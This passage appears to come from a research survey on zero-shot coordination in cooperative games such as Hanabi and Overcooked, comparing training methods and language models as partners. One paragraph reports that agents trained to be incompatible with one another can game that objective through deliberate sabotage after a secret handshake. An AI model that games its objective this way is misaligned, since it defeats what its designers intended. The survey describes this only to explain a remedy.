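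These results date from June 2025, before Forkel and colleagues published their high-entropy agents. They also come from very few training runs. The self-play and fictitious co-play entries each used one seed, so small differences between the middle entries mean little.

An earlier test supports using human data to build agents that play with real people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared experts, who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours, with two agents built from human games. The experimenters disguised the agents with random usernames and delayed their moves. Both agents outscored the experts when paired with a range of unfamiliar players. The agents tended to do better with non-experts, while the experts did better with other experts, though the groups were small and the margins of error large. The experts may also have been less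 used to playing with strangers, since many advanced players mostly play with people they know.

### Training with varied partners

An agent can also prepare for strangers by learning to adapt to many conventions, whereas other-play looks for one way of playing that needs no adaptation. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues introduced an influential version of the adaptive approach, fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with self-play agents and their earlier versions as partners. The earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners, as Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani explain in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025).

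Strouse and colleagues found that people in Overcooked scored higher with these agents than with several alternatives, and preferred them. The method transferred poorly to Hanabi. For their challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues trained 36 self-play agents and saved four versions of each, but the agent that learned from all 144 did no better than other-play. One explanation is that 36 agents can cover most of the routes through a small kitchen, but only a tiny part of the possible ways to use hints.

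#### Relabelling the partner

Symmetries can expand such a collection at little cost. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, take a fixed set of partners $\Pi$ and train a newcomer $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_j \sim \Pi,\; \phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\phi(\pi), \pi_j)\big].$$

The program relabels the newcomer's observations and actions, which to the newcomer is the same as applying the opposite relabelling to the partner. A partner that always uses red hints for one purpose will seem to use blue hints for it in another episode. Other-play also relabels agents at random, but both players are learning and can drop a code that stops working. Here the partners never change, so the newcomer must work out which version of the code its partner seems to be using.

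A two-round lever game shows the benefit of relabelling. There are ten levers, each worth 1 if both players pull it, and each player sees the other's choice after the first round. The newcomer trains with five partners, each of whom always pulls the same lever, with no two sharing a lever. It then plays with new partners who between them use all ten. Without relabelling, the newcomer learns to pull one of the five familiar levers first and then copy its partner, which averages $\tfrac15 + 1 = 1.2$ in training. With the new partners, it averages only $\tfrac1{10} + \tfrac5{10} = 0.6$, because it never learned to copy the other five levers. With relabelling, it sees partners pull every lever during training and averages $\tfrac1{10} + 1 = 1.1$ with both sets of partners. Hammond and colleagues got these scores in their experiment.

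In Hanabi, newcomers trained with six partners at a time, taken from existing collections of agents. They were then tested with either the remaining agents in the same collection or agents trained by another method.

| Training partners | Test partners | Ordinary best response | With relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | Unseen SAD | 13.09 | 15.40 |
| SAD | Other-play | 15.69 | 17.72 |
| Independent Q-learning | Unseen independent Q-learning | 15.04 | 16.08 |
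| Independent Q-learning | Other-play | 15.71 | 16.42 |
| Other-play | Unseen other-play | 19.27 | 19.39 |

Relabelling helped most when the training partners used colours in arbitrary ways. It made no significant difference with other-play partners, whose play hardly changes when the colours are relabelled. Training with more partners also helped. With a single SAD partner, the average score with unseen SAD agents was 9.12 even after relabelling.

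Newcomers trained with relabelled SAD partners scored significantly worse with off-belief agents than newcomers trained without relabelling. Off-belief agents need explicit colour information for about 65% of the cards they play, but the newcomers trained with relabelling had learned to avoid colour hints because they couldn't predict how a partner would respond. So in Hanabi, relabelling taught agents to avoid risky signals as well as to adapt to them, and this avoidance lowered scores when a partner read those signals literally. Hammond and colleagues' statement that the method always improves performance is therefore too strong.

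#### Changing the task

Jha and colleagues (2025) vary the environment and keep a single training partner. After their gridworld experiment, they applied the same idea to Overcooked by generating a vast number of solvable kitchens. No fixed routine works in all of them, so an agent has to watch what its partner does. They report that their agents scored higher with people than agents trained with competing methods, and that people rated them higher.

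This result fits the earlier evidence about unfamiliar situations in Overcooked, but it says less about Hanabi, where clashing codes matter more.

#### Partners that fail on purpose

Some methods seek variety by training partners that work badly with one another. Loo and colleagues describe one that gives agent $j$ the objective

$$J_{\mathrm{SP}}(\pi_j) - \lambda \max_{k \ne j} J_{\mathrm{XP}}(\pi_j, \pi_k),$$

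which rewards a high score with its own partner and a low one with every other agent in the collection. The hope is that each agent will discover a different convention. But an agent can also satisfy this objective through sabotage. It can use its first few moves as a secret handshake and then play badly on purpose if its partner doesn't respond correctly. A newcomer learns little from such a partner.

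One remedy starts some training episodes from positions that mismatched partners have reached, then rewards the agent for playing well with its own partner from there. The agent can no longer treat an unusual position as proof that it should sabotage the game. Loo and colleagues reduce the amount of play needed in the real environment by training a model of it and letting the agents practise inside that model.

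Rational policy gradient (Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversarial search to find partners that expose an agent's weaknesses, but each partner may learn only by maximising its own reward with some possible teammate. The search can influence which teammate that is, and so which convention the partner learns, but it never rewards the partner for failing. Lauffer and colleagues used the method to find weaknesses, train more robust agents and produce varied partners, in tests that included Overcooked and small versions of Hanabi.

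#### Partners with different incentives

Agents from different makers may also have trained with different rewards. In Overcooked, designers often add small rewards for steps such as putting an onion in a pot, because deliveries are rare early in training. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) trained ten populations with different weights on these rewards. Each population produced one agent, and the ten agents then voted on every move.

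The test partners came from ordinary team training with other, randomly chosen reward weights. In one kitchen, a single agent trained with the standard weights scored 20.6. A vote among ten such agents more than tripled that score, to 67.4, and the best version of the method scored 131.4. Across three kitchens, the best versions scored 64% to 119% more than the vote among standard agents, so varying the rewards helped beyond voting alone.

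#### Learning when to lead

All these methods mostly prepare an agent to follow its partner, which can keep a team in a poor convention even when the partner would readily switch to a better one. *ConventionPlay* addresses this by training the agent with some partners that can adapt.

The method first trains a population in self-play and sorts its members into conventions according to how well they score with one another. It then trains a second group, whose members each learn to adapt to some of the conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both groups. It doesn't know which conventions a new partner can follow, so it learns to try a better convention first and switch to the partner's if the partner doesn't follow.

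A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose that a game lasts $T$ rounds, the partner's present convention pays $v$ per round and a better one pays $w$. The agent tries the better convention for $k$ rounds, earning nothing, and the partner then switches with probability $a$. Trying is worth it when

$$a > \frac{kv}{(T-k)(w-v)}.$$

In a 20-round game with a four-round trial and payoffs of 1 and 2, trying the better convention is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner is adaptable is above 25%. In a shorter game, the agent should more often accept the convention it finds.

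*ConventionPlay* reports tests in three tasks: a 20-round matching game, a task in which two agents must meet at a landmark, and a simulated factory job called Task-Relay. The table gives normalised scores for the versions of these tasks in which every convention has a different value. The adaptive partners could follow only some of the conventions.

| Task | Partner | Fictitious co-play | ConventionPlay |
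|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Fixed | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching game | Adaptive | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed | 56.5 | 60.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Adaptive | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptive | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Fictitious co-play did especially badly with adaptive partners in Task-Relay because the two agents often waited for each other to commit. Hayler and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which two driverless Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other through.

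In the matching game, ConventionPlay agents kept trying alternatives for three to six rounds with a partner that couldn't change, while most other agents gave in within three. The paper reports that this reduced performance with fixed partners by 0% to 5%. The loss was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 there, and the best alternative method scored 81.3. ConventionPlay's advantage with adaptive partners also depends on which method it is compared with. In the matching game, another method scored 48.1, much closer to ConventionPlay than fictitious co-play was. All the test partners were programs, so the results don't show whether people would follow such an agent's lead or find it stubborn.

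### Language models as partners

Language models learn from human writing, so they might share some of the associations that people use to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues found some support for this in Hint-Guess, a game where a player uses the relationship between a hint and the cards to work out which card is meant. Models that chose one move at a time matched the scores of people in an earlier study and used the same strategies, but they sometimes failed in ways that people probably wouldn't. Models that wrote complete programs resorted to rules such as alphabetical order.

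Alphabetical order can be a good rule. In one very small version of Hanabi, the models' programs all matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2 and got almost perfect scores together. Methods that ignore labels would take a safe option there and score lower.

Full games of Hanabi are harder. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues tested 17 models in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. The model teams kept their points after losing all their lives, so they would score lower under the human-proxy challenge's rules. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

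Ramesh and colleagues tried mixed teams with two of the models, Grok-3-mini and o4-mini. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. A team with one Grok-3-mini player and the rest o4-mini scored between the two, without the collapse that self-play agents suffer with unfamiliar partners. This may mean that the models rely less on private codes than self-play agents do. But the test covered only one pair of models, and teams that score 11 to 15 points lose so many points through ordinary mistakes that clashing conventions may be hard to detect.

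Dizdarević and colleagues tested another model, DeepSeek-R1, with their human proxies. In two-player games, it averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when the prompt also described the H-group conventions, but its median score was 0 in both cases. In three-player games, it averaged 14.38 without the description and 14.62 with it. Both scores were higher than those of any other entry that followed the data limit, though nobody had entered an off-belief agent. Each result comes from only 100 games. Telling a model about its partners' conventions can evidently help, but someone has to know those conventions in advance.

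Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on another model's ratings of possible moves. When the prompt included deductions about the cards, this training raised its Hanabi score by 7.5 points. They didn't design the training to remove arbitrary conventions, and they measured the Hanabi gains only in teams of copies of the same model.

Hayler and colleagues came closest to trying a remedy like other-play. They gave models a shared instruction to avoid arbitrary signals and roles, which serves the same purpose as a training method that designers agree on in advance. They also had one model search for a better instruction by testing candidates on the cat-and-dog game and a game about crossing a fragile bridge. The instruction it found told models to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations by the partner. It was about a third as long as the handwritten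 version and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast across the test games. It also gave modest gains when models from different companies wrote programs to play together.

Telling a model about its partner can make it do worse. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing the cat-and-dog game with an identical copy of itself, it revealed the animal about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Instead, it turned the light on whether it saw a cat or a dog, so its partner learned nothing from the light. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal much less often than GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues left for future work tests in Overcooked, where models could adapt to a partner during play.
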